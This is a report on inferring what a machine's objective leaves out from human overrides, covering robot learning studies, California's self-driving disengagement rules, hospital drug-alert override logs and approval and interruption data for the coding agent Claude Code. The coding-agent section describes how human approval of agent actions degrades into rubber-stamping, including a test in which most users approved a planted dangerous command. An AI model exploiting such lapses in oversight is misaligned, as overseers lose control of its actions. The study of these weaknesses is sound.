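| 1 | (−1, −1) | −(w₁ + w₂) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ |

Action 3 is best if the weights add up to more than zero, action 1 is best if they add up to less, and all three actions tie if they add up to zero. No weights make action 2 the only best choice, but someone could have a good reason to order it if actions 1 and 3 both involve enemy fire, which neither feature measures.

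A single order for action 2 might be a slip. But under the choice rule, the probability of that order is at most one in three, whatever the weights. Even with the best-fitting weights, the chance that someone orders it in at least 8 of 10 such rounds is only 0.3%.

The test for missing features uses a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot fits weights to that order alone and checks whether they make the ordered action best. If the features are complete, nearly all orders should pass. If too few pass, the robot keeps obeying after the trial, because it can't rely on its estimate of what the person wants. The robot doesn't need to know how noisy the person is, since a wrong β rescales all the weights without changing which action is best.

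In the simulations, the person chose among 10 actions and cared about 10 features, with β set to 2. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. A ten-order trial period improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others. But the simulated people followed the choice rule exactly, which real people don't.

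Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still learned the right weights eventually, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few. But extra features also make a missing one harder to detect. For one of ten actions to be best, it must beat the other nine, and nine adjustable weights can almost always be set so that it does. A robot that lacked only one of the ten features in this simulation could therefore find weights that explain practically any single order, and the test would not detect the missing feature. The test works best when people choose among many options and the objective has few terms.

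In a log of acceptances and refusals, each choice has only two options, so a single weight can explain any refusal if it can take either sign. But an analyst usually knows the signs, because completed tasks are good and flying time is bad. The analyst can then count how often operators refuse proposals that are better than the current plan on every coded term, since no weights with the known signs can explain those refusals. Some will occur even if the objective is complete, so the analyst should compare the count with a baseline rejection rate.

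An algorithm also has to fit one set of weights to all the choices together, because checking them one at a time can miss contradictions between them. Suppose an operator refuses a schedule that adds one unit of priority for three more minutes of flying, then accepts one that adds a unit for six more minutes. Each choice alone is consistent with some weights, but no weights explain both, because the unit would have to be worth less than three minutes and more than six. Perhaps the operator refused the first schedule because its route passed a gun, which the objective doesn't account for.

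### Estimating weights and confidence together

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate the weights and the noise level at the same time. Their version of the choice rule is

P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(x′))

Here *x* is a whole movement of a robot arm, and the sum covers the other movements the person might have shown it. The minus sign appears because the features Φ are costs.

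A high β means nearly random choices in Milli and colleagues' paper but nearly perfect ones in Bobu and colleagues' paper, so the β of 2 in the obedience simulations corresponds to 0.5 on Bobu and colleagues' scale. Their β plays the same role as *k* in the earlier model of overrides. They call it "situational confidence" because a low value means that the robot's features explain the person's behaviour poorly.

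The robot starts with a probability b(θ, β) for each combination of weights and confidence. After each demonstration, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β) / Σ P(x | θ′, β′) × b(θ′, β′)

The update multiplies each combination's probability by how well that combination predicted the demonstration, then rescales the results to add up to 1. All the weight vectors must have the same length (norm). Otherwise, doubling the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged, and β would have no fixed meaning.

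The three-action example shows how this works. Treat the features as benefits, and suppose that the weights are either (½, ½) or (−½, −½) and that β is either 3 or 0.1. Each combination starts at 25%:

| Weights | β | After an order for action 2 | After an order for action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 3 | 6% | 59% |
| (½, ½) | 0.1 | 44% | 23% |
| (−½, −½) | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| (−½, −½) | 0.1 | 44% | 19% |

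An order for action 3 is evidence for the positive weights and high confidence. An order for action 2 gives no evidence about which weights are right, but it raises the probability of low confidence from 50% to 88%. A second such order would raise it to 98%.

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's objective covered efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. The researchers told people what to aim for, which was sometimes something the robot had no feature for:

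| What people aimed for | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from the person's body | No | No clear weights, with low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident but wrong preference for avoiding the laptop |
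| Stay close to the table | Yes | Unclear weights from single demonstrations, but the right ones from all 12 together |

The different starting position caused trouble because some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. A feature the robot already had could explain these demonstrations, so the robot gave no warning. When other people's paths passed close to the laptop, the robot's confidence was low.

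The table task produced the opposite error. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the best path dropped straight down and then moved along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually. They cared about the feature the robot had, but they understood "close to the table" differently, which made their demonstrations look noisy. In a planner, a poor fit could likewise mean that a term has the wrong formula, and then adding another term would be the wrong fix.

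### Corrections that take more effort than necessary

A robot that learns while someone is pushing it has no time to compare every combination of weights and confidence. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a faster method for this case in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. Suppose someone pushes the robot's arm away from their body and the push also happens to lower it. A robot whose objective includes distance from the table but not distance from people would ordinarily learn to keep its arm lower.

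The faster method calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else. The estimate of confidence is

β̂ = n / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where *u* is the actual push, *u\** is the gentlest sufficient one and *n* is the number of directions in which the person can push, counting one for each joint. Take an arm with seven joints and a push with a squared size of 10. If the gentlest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 7 / 2 = 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, β̂ is 7 / 18, or about 0.4.

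To find out which estimates counted as low, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their corrections. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot's features included the one being corrected (p = 0.0017). The robot could then convert each new estimate into a probability that its features explained the correction, and change its weights less when that probability was low.

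A user study with 12 participants compared this robot with one that learned fully from every push. When people corrected something outside the robot's objective, the cautious robot ended up closer to the movement they wanted (p = 0.001), and they reported less unwanted learning (p = 0.0046). When the objective included the relevant feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. The study was too small to show that they are equally good in that case, but it found no obvious disadvantage to the cautious method.

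The cautious robot largely ignores corrections it can't explain, which keeps it from learning the wrong objective but doesn't help it learn the right one. An analyst looking for a missing term should keep those corrections. For a planner, the number of edits could measure effort. If an operator makes eight edits to gain one unit of priority that a single edit would have gained, the other seven need an explanation. The operator may have been routing drones around a gun or struggling with the interface.

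Bobu and colleagues say their method's biggest limitation is that a missing term can pass for slight noise. This is more likely when the robot has many features, because some combination of weights will probably explain any single correction, even if that combination has nothing to do with what the person wanted. The remedy is to collect more corrections in more varied situations, since one wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all. They also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A careless operator and one with an unmodelled concern could both produce a low β.

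An analyst can partly distinguish a misspecified objective from a careless operator by estimating β for the same operator in different situations. If β is 0.75 on routes over open sea and 0.1 on routes past villages, the objective may be missing something about villages. General carelessness should lower both values. Comparing different operators would be less informative because people differ greatly in how consistently they choose.

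### Options that the person did not have

The choice rules above compare what someone chose with the alternatives they had. An algorithm can therefore infer the wrong objective if it assumes the wrong alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never notice the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

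Freedman and her co-authors simulated this kind of error in four grid worlds, where a robot had to learn how much a person disliked lava and long journeys. They varied which paths the person could choose from and which ones the robot assumed were available. The loss in this table is the reward that the robot missed because of its wrong assumption:

| Could the person choose the best path? | Paths the robot assumed | Average loss |
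|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's and others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses, the highest of which was 24.7. In one example, the person had two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot left out the worse path and assumed that several shorter, safer ones were available. The person's choice was the worst of the options the robot considered, so it inferred that they wanted long paths through lava.

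Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But for an analyst looking for missing terms, each added option is another that the person's choice has to beat, so more choices will look inexplicable. Suppose the planner considered but never displayed a plan D with 10 units of priority, 5 minutes between tasks and 1 minute under fire. Plan D is better than plan B on priority and equal on everything else. If the analyst assumes that the operator could have picked D, keeping B makes no sense even with a term for exposure, and the analyst will look for yet another term.

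A log should record which plans were on the screen. In OPS-USERS this is easy for refusals, because the operator chose between only two schedules. It is harder for edits, because operators can't foresee every schedule they could have reached.

### Asking about features that people left unclear

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, add a way for the robot to ask for help. The method relies on people's tendency to keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it. If someone shows a robot ten times how to carry coffee, the cup may stay upright every time while its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup.

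The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Because a spread that is large for one feature may be normal for another, it compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations where people did or did not try to control the feature. It then infers which set of features people most probably left unclear, names them in a sentence, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

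This method works on a list of features the robot already has, so it can't discover one that nobody has thought of. In some simulations, the researchers added irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork, and had the language model GPT-5.2 remove any that a typical person would not consider necessary. This kept the number of questions manageable, but it could also remove a concern that is unusual or known only to specialists, which is the kind designers tend to overlook.

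With simulated people, the robot generally learned the right weights faster from targeted questions than from questions about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without guidance, first showed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best test movements, the robot's performance rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed the movement.

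Most of this advantage came from how the robot used the answers. After naming a feature, it gave that feature extra weight when learning from the new demonstrations. Without this adjustment, its performance fell by 0.017 even though it had named the feature. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. A specific question may therefore be useful mainly because the analyst knows what the answer is about. The question also helped people focus, as those who only watched the robot move often misjudged which feature it had misunderstood.

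The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the researchers did not test with real people whether it could find the feature by itself. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance.

An analyst could also use variation to test a candidate term that is not in the formula. If exposure to enemy fire varies by about four minutes across the planner's plans but by only one minute across the plans that operators finish editing, the operators may be controlling exposure even though the planner ignores it. As in the robot study, the analyst would need a comparison to rule out other explanations, such as that operators might have edited only plans for quiet areas.

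### A goodness-of-fit score for a whole plan

Many industrial planners solve linear programs, in which the objective is a weighted sum of the decisions and each constraint is a straight-line limit. Ordinary optimisation starts with the weights and finds the best plan. Inverse optimisation starts with a plan and looks for weights that would make it the best. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, propose a measure of how well this works, called the coefficient of complementarity:

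ρ = 1 − (distance to the nearest plan that some weights make optimal) / (average distance to all the constraints)

It runs from 0 to 1 and resembles R², the usual measure of fit in regression.

Suppose a planner divides up to 10 flying hours between searching and tracking. There are three constraints: neither activity can have fewer than 0 hours, and together they can't exceed 10. With a weighted sum, the best plan always lies on at least one of these limits. Three operators edit the plan differently:

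| Hours of search | Hours of tracking | Distances to the three limits | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5, 5 and 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4, 5 and 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 3 and 2.83 | 0.04 |

The operator who schedules three hours each of searching and tracking leaves four hours unused. If only those two activities mattered, the operator should have used the remaining hours, or flown less if flying did harm. The low score suggests that something else matters, such as a reserve of fuel for emergencies.

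The objective can be incomplete even when the score is perfect. The even split of 5 hours each scores 1 because it is optimal if an hour of searching is worth exactly as much as an hour of tracking. But with those weights, 10 hours of searching and none of tracking would be just as good. If the operator insists on an even split, they may want a balance that no weighted sum of the two can express.

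The score also depends on the constraints. Suppose a new rule limits searching to 9 hours. The operator who chose 3 and 3 is far from this limit, so adding the limit raises the average distance, and ρ rises from 0.04 to 0.24 even though the plan and its best explanation are the same. Analysts should therefore compare scores only between plans with similar constraints and be wary of any general cut-off for a good fit.

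Chan and colleagues developed the score for a single plan. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) extends it to many plans, which suits an override log better. An operator might once leave four hours unused by mistake, but a low score across hundreds of edited plans would need another explanation.

### What each method needs from a log

An ordinary log that records only whether people accepted each plan is not enough for any of these methods:

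| Method | What the log must contain | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| First-order test (Milli and colleagues) | The person's choice, and the features of every option they had | Simulations |
| Weights and confidence (Bobu and colleagues) | The full plan or edit, the feasible alternatives and, for the faster version, the effort involved | A robot arm in a laboratory |
| Checking the options (Freedman and colleagues) | Which alternatives the person could choose and had noticed | Simulations |
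| Variation between demonstrations (Merker and colleagues) | Several plans by the same person for similar tasks, and a list of candidate features | Simulations and a robot arm in a laboratory |
| Goodness of fit (Chan and colleagues) | The final plan and all its constraints | Examples from production planning and cancer therapy |

In the robot experiments, the researchers could also check the algorithm's answer because they had told people what to want, which isn't the case when a planner is in live use. A planning team could run a similar check in a training exercise by asking operators to protect the drones from enemy fire, removing exposure to that fire from the planner's objective, and checking whether the algorithm gives a warning. The team would then restore the term and check that the warning disappears. If the algorithm fails either check, a warning from the live log would be little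 evidence that the objective is misspecified.

Even if a warning passes these checks, the analyst still doesn't know which term is missing. The analyst can rank the corrections by how poorly the best weights explain them, then read the worst fifty alongside fifty that the weights explain well. If most of the poorly explained corrections concern routes past villages, a term for passing villages is a candidate to test on new corrections.

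## What fielded systems record when a person intervenes

The algorithms in the previous section ran on records that researchers designed for the purpose. Working systems record interventions for other reasons, such as informing a regulator or making a doctor justify ignoring a warning. To use such a record to find a term missing from the machine's objective, an analyst needs to know what the machine was about to do and what the person objected to. California's reports on self-driving cars, hospitals' logs of drug alerts and the approval data from coding agents each leave out part of this information.

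### Which takeovers counted in California

A self-driving car plans its next few seconds of driving, and a safety driver who takes the wheel overrides that plan. From 2014 until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested such cars on public roads to report some of these takeovers, called disengagements, every year. The regulation, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the car or its operators detected a failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, the second condition was that someone's safety, or the vehicle's, required the technology to be off.

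Companies had to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, including the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it. They also had to explain the cause, such as bad weather or road works, in words a non-technical reader could follow. They had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

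The second condition requires a judgement about what would have happened without the intervention. A driver who brakes for a cyclist never finds out whether the car would have braked in time. The regulation did not say how to make this judgement or who should make it, so the companies that wrote the reports decided first.

Suppose a company's drivers take over 100 times in a year. They do so 10 times because the trip is over, 20 times because the software signals a fault, and 70 times because they are worried about what the car will do. The company replays those 70 cases in a simulator, and the car hits something in 15 of them. The company reports 35 disengagements if it counts only the faults and the simulated collisions, but 90 if it trusts its drivers' judgement of what safety required. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the rule, the DMV described the old duty as covering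 any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", and on that reading the company should have reported all 100.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The last full set of annual reports covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The DMV published them in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) and warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

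Disengagement counts depend on where companies drive as well as on how they count. Suppose that two companies use the same counting rules and each drive 100,000 miles in identical cars, which need a takeover once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles on city streets. The company that does 90% of its driving on freeways would report 19 disengagements, and the one that does 90% in the city would report 91. Readers could not correct for this, because companies had to report the type of road for disengagements but not for miles driven.

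A company's disengagement rate could also rise while its cars improved. Companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. A company that moved its most reliable routes from testing to deployment would therefore remove many easy miles from its reports and leave the difficult ones. Telling safety drivers to take over sooner would also raise the rate.

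The written descriptions are the part of these reports most likely to help identify a missing term in the objective. If drivers repeatedly took over because the car was passing close to cyclists, the objective might put too little weight on keeping a distance from them. But the regulation did not require the reports to include the path the car had planned or the one the driver took instead, so an analyst could not calculate how much extra distance the driver wanted.

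The reports also omit the times when a car passed a cyclist and the driver did not take over. If 40% of takeovers happen near cyclists, the objective may be missing something about cyclists, or the cars may spend 40% of their time near cyclists. To calculate the override rate in situations where the candidate term is at stake, an analyst needs to know how often those situations occurred.

### California's rules since April 2026

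On 28 April 2026, the DMV announced the replacement rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The agency dropped disengagement reports because it believed they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Commenters had also complained that companies might have to report large numbers of routine deactivations.

Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is degraded or inhibited. What else a company reports depends on its permit, according to *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the DMV's memo to manufacturers:

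| Permit | Reports on the cars' operation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Takeovers after system failures, hard braking, miles | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | Immobilised vehicles, hard braking, miles | Monthly |
| Deployment | Immobilised vehicles, takeovers after system failures, miles | Quarterly |

In deployment, the duty to report takeovers applies to self-driving cars that need a user ready to take over. All permit holders must report collisions and, since 1 July, any notice from a police officer who believes one of their cars broke a traffic law. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, a tracker of new rules, lists the regulations as in force, so these duties apply at the end of 2026 unless the DMV amends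 them.

The hard-braking reports avoid one weakness of the old system because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. In the version the DMV described in February, a braking event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Two companies should therefore count the same event in the same way. But the measurement alone does not distinguish a hard stop for a child, which is good driving, from a hard stop for a plastic bag.

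The new reports may be worse than the old ones for finding a term missing from a car's objective. Suppose a car passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare, exactly as its objective specifies, and the driver takes over. The old rule made the company report this if safety required the takeover, but under the new rule the company can argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV wanted data on faults, free of "operational decisions or conservative safety practices", and a driver's objection to a car that works as designed could easily look like a conservative practice. The company can still record such takeovers itself, but the public reports need not include them.

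### Menus that record who decided

Hospitals often ask for a reason for each override, which California's reports gave only in summary. An alert, unlike a plan, concerns one step in what a person is already doing, such as writing a prescription, and it usually comes from a fixed rule instead of a score. A consideration that the rule leaves out is the equivalent of a term missing from the score.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.4 million alerts issued at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors could cancel the prescription, change it or override the alert. They overrode 95.2% of alerts. For each override, the software prompted them to choose a reason from a menu and then offered a box for comments.

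| Menu option | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 43.4% |
| No reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 3.0% |
| All others, including comments | 2.7% |

The menu would have revealed little even if every doctor had filled it in carefully, because none of its options gives a medical reason for overriding the alert. "Physician approved override" only restates that a physician overrode it, and the other options mostly record who took responsibility or which topic the physician had reviewed. Such a menu may help a hospital establish who was accountable for a decision, but an analyst can't use it to find out what the rule left out.

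The number of requests probably discouraged careful answers too. Over the whole period, doctors together faced the menu about 4,500 times a day. They typed comments for only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single letter or the same letter repeated. Roughly one override in a thousand had a meaningful comment.

Some of these comments are still useful. One doctor wrote that a patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, so the patient had received all the prescriptions that day. A rule that checks for duplicate prescriptions could easily leave out this kind of convenience. A single comment can't show how often this happens, but the hospital could look for other patients whose refills were out of step and check whether doctors override alerts for them unusually often.

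Alsaidan and colleagues also had two reviewers examine the medical records behind 307 overrides. The reviewers judged that 246 of the alerts had followed their rules, and that doctors had been right to override 244 of the 307. At least 246 + 244 − 307 = 183 alerts, or about 60%, must therefore be in both groups. In those cases the rule worked as written and the doctor still had a good reason to ignore the alert, as one would expect if the rule was missing a consideration.

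The clearest case is the egg-allergy alert. All 40 such alerts in the sample had appeared correctly, yet the reviewers agreed with 38 of the overrides. Across the hospitals, most overridden egg-allergy alerts concerned children's vaccines or the fat emulsions in intravenous feeding. The rule may not have accounted for how much risk a particular product posed to a particular patient. The reviewers could reach this kind of conclusion because they had the patient's whole record, since the menu gave them almost no information.

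The overall figure of 79.5% for justified overrides may not represent overrides in general, because the sample had similar numbers of most alert types, whether common or rare. Duplicate-drug alerts made up 79% of all overrides but only 37 of the 307 in the sample. Weighting each type by its share of overrides raises the estimate to about 87%, though this depends heavily on those 37 duplicate-drug overrides. Reviewers agreed with only 16 of 37 overrides of the new-drug-allergy alert, so a high overall share of justified overrides can hide a type of alert that doctors often override without justification, putting patients at risk.

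### Menus that record why

Other hospitals have offered more informative options. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and collected the reasons that doctors gave. Several of them point to different faults:

| Reason for the override | What it could mean |
|---|---|
| The patient has tolerated the drug before | The rule ignores the patient's experience with the drug |
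| The allergy record is inaccurate | The rule has a wrong fact |
| There is no reasonable alternative | The rule ignores what else the doctor could prescribe |
| The benefit outweighs the risk | The rule considers only risk, or gives it too much weight |
| The doctor will monitor the patient | The doctor accepts the warning and will manage the risk |

An analyst could begin with the first and third rows, which suggest missing considerations, and send the second to whoever maintains the records. But a menu lists only the reasons its designers thought of, so a consideration that nobody foresaw will end up under "other", often without a comment.

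A stated reason may also be a poor one. In the studies that Poly and colleagues surveyed, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The studies covered different hospitals and used different criteria, so some of this variation may come from how reviewers judged the overrides.

Busy doctors may click the first option on the menu. A hospital could test for this by randomizing the order of the options. If "will monitor" accounts for 40% of overrides when it is at the top and 15% when it is at the bottom, many of the doctors who choose it are probably not reporting what they intend to do.

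### Overrides that postpone a decision

People also override advice that they may follow later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 US primary care clinics. The alert proposed starting or increasing a medicine, and doctors had to accept the proposal, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it before they could continue.

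The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (60%), for these reasons:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review the chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

The first three reasons account for 88% of the overrides, and in all of them the doctor postponed the decision. If the selected reasons were sincere, doctors openly disagreed in at most the remaining 92 cases, or 7% of the times the alert appeared. An engineer who treated the 60% override rate as disagreement would have greatly overestimated the rule's faults.

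The alert's timing explains some of the delay. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's record, often before the two had spoken. One doctor commented, "Never met him yet." At that point, a doctor who disagreed might also have chosen "will review the chart" just to close the window. The hospital could test this by checking whether a second blood pressure reading followed each promise to take one.

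Doctors could also defer the alert without giving a justification, and they did so 182 times. In 18 of those cases they deferred it again at a later visit. These doctors may have been short of time or used deferral to avoid the question. A log that kept only overrides and acceptances would leave out these deferrals.

The trial shows why doctors' actions after an override matter. Orders that matched the advice were more common among doctors who saw the alert (49.9%) than among a comparison group who never saw it (34.6%), even though the doctors who saw it overrode it most of the time. Some of them presumably overrode the alert and then placed the recommended order another way. The totals do not show which overrides ended like this, so an analyst would have to link each alert to the patient's later prescriptions.

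Acceptance was also hard to define, because doctors who accepted a recommendation still had to sign the resulting order. For the blood test that accompanied the medicine, they placed an order in 28% of cases and signed about a third of those, so the acceptance rate was 28% counting orders placed or 9% counting orders signed. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed for a medicine by mistake. One patient found a drug on their list that they had never taken, and the doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding.

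The comments in this log are more useful than those from Riyadh. Several doctors mentioned facts about the patient, such as a dangerous reaction to the recommended drug. One disagreed because the patient was elderly and had a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) below 160, while the alert used a limit of 140 for everyone. This suggests a candidate term, an allowance for age, which an analyst could test by comparing override rates for older and younger patients with readings of 140 to 160. If doctors override alerts for older patients much more often in that range but not above it, the comment probably describes a wider disagreement with the rule.

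### Approvals and interruptions of a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, run and correct software. Its users can intervene by refusing an action before it starts or by interrupting the agent while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's study of both kinds of intervention in its own agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

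Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users supervising in a different way. People who let the agent run can only stop a bad action after it starts, so they interrupt more often than people who approve each action and can refuse a bad one beforehand. This would explain why the two changes occur together, even though the first alone might suggest growing trust and the second growing dissatisfaction.

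Suppose that users dislike 10 of every 100 steps, whatever their experience:

| | Approves every step | Lets the agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses before the step starts | 7 | 0 |
| Interrupts during the step | 3 | 6 |
| Misses | 0 | 4 |
| **Interruption rate** | **3%** | **6%** |
| **All interventions** | **10%** | **6%** |

The interruption rate doubles when the user stops approving each step, although the user intervenes less often overall and the agent is no worse. An analyst measuring how often people object must therefore count both refusals and interruptions.

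However, a change in the mix of sessions is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If people interrupted a fixed share of steps in each kind of session, and both kinds had the same number of steps, the published figures would require interruption rates of 1% in sessions with some manual approval and 21% in the others, which is possible but not very plausible. Experienced users may also approve more actions automatically in sessions where they still approve some by hand, or give the agent harder work.

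The increase in automatic approval doesn't necessarily reflect greater trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text that The Greek Courier reposted, notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some people may just be changing the settings to match preferences they already had. People who disliked the agent are also unlikely to have reached 750 sessions.

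Later figures from Anthropic show how much the override rate depends on what people have to approve. According to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), users of the same product approved 97% of requests to run a single command, an override rate of 3%, but rejected 39% of multi-step plans.

Plans contain more choices that a user might dislike, and rejecting a plan may be an easy way to ask for a small change. Commands come up far more often. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain routine commands automatically, so the 97% covers only the commands that still required a decision.

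A high approval rate for commands is also weak evidence that users read them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that only 143 of 1,053 paid testers stopped a plainly dangerous command that researchers had put in one of the prompts. Since August 2026, a separate program has made most of these decisions by default, so approval rates from before and after the change will not measure the same thing.

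*Habituation at the Gate*, described in the same blog post, provides some evidence from outside Anthropic that people change how they review an agent's work. It analyses more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The post treats this as a move towards rubber-stamping. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, so the analysis would need an independent measure of code quality to separate the two explanations.

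Whether anyone could use these records to detect a missing term depends on who has them. A coding agent has no weighted sum for an engineer to extend, but it can still neglect something users care about, such as leaving unrelated files alone. Someone who has only counts of approvals and interruptions could not detect this, but someone with the full session record could, because it contains the agent's commands and whatever the user typed after stopping it. A user who interrupts and types "don't touch the tests" is objecting, while one who types a password they forgot to provide is giving the agent information it lacked.

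### A minimal record

A planning team that designs its own log can avoid many of these gaps. The table shows what the log could record for one operator decision in the drone example, and why each field is worth keeping.

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan shown | Plan A, with every route and time | What exactly did the operator refuse? |
| Alternatives | Plan B, the current plan | Did the operator have a better option, or dislike them all? |
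| Scores by term | A: priority 100, flying −8. B: priority 90, flying −10 | Could different weights explain the choice? |
| State | Positions, fuel, weather and known guns at 14:02 | Did the planner lack a fact? |
| What the operator viewed | Comparison screen for 11 seconds, threat map for 4 | Did the operator examine the plan, and could they have noticed the exposure? |
| Edit | Tried to remove the northern task, then kept plan B | What did the operator want to change? |
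| Reason | "Too long near the guns" | Was it an objection, a delay or a new fact? |
| Operator's load | Three alerts waiting, sixth hour of the shift | Did time pressure or tiredness affect the decision? |
| Outcome | Plan B flown, no losses, northern task added an hour later | Did the override help, and did the operator follow the advice later? |

The total score is not enough, because totals of 92 and 80 would not show that plan A was better on both coded terms. That result rules out a wrong weight as the explanation.

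The log should record the plan and the state in enough detail for an analyst to calculate terms later that nobody had thought of before. If it holds complete routes and the positions of known guns, the analyst can work out the exposure of every past proposal a year later, but if it holds only minutes of flying and units of priority, the team has to start collecting data again. The state should include both the data the planner used and any corrections that arrived later, because otherwise the log would not show a storm that nobody had entered in the planner.

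The log must also include plans that operators accepted or ignored. California's reports left out uneventful driving, so no one could calculate how often drivers objected in a given situation. If full entries take up too much space, the team can keep every override and a random tenth of the acceptances, then count each of those acceptances ten times. With 100 overrides and 900 acceptances, the log would hold 190 entries, and calculating the override rate without the weighting would give 53% instead of 10%.

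Software can fill in most of the fields without bothering the operator, but it has to ask for the reason. Operators will give better reasons if it seldom asks. If the hospitals in Riyadh had asked about a random 1% of overrides, doctors would have faced about 45 questions a day between them instead of 4,500, and a pharmacist could have followed up the unclear answers while the doctors still remembered the cases. The options should name considerations, such as danger, timing or an error in the data, and include "not now" so that operators don't have to invent an objection.

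The outcome is the hardest field to complete, because the log can't record what would have happened under the refused plan. How long to keep watching depends on the decision. An hour may be enough to see whether a drone operator adds a task again, but a doctor may not prescribe a recommended medicine until the next visit.

Operators also need to know who will read the log, because a supervisor could use it against them. It records how long they looked at each screen and how often they disagreed with the planner. Polish job-centre clerks feared trouble if someone questioned their decisions, and they rarely changed the computer's result. A team that wants operators to give honest reasons for disagreeing could store those reasons under a code that supervisors can't link to a name. An analyst could still compare decisions made by the same operator and check whether an objection comes from many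 people or only one.

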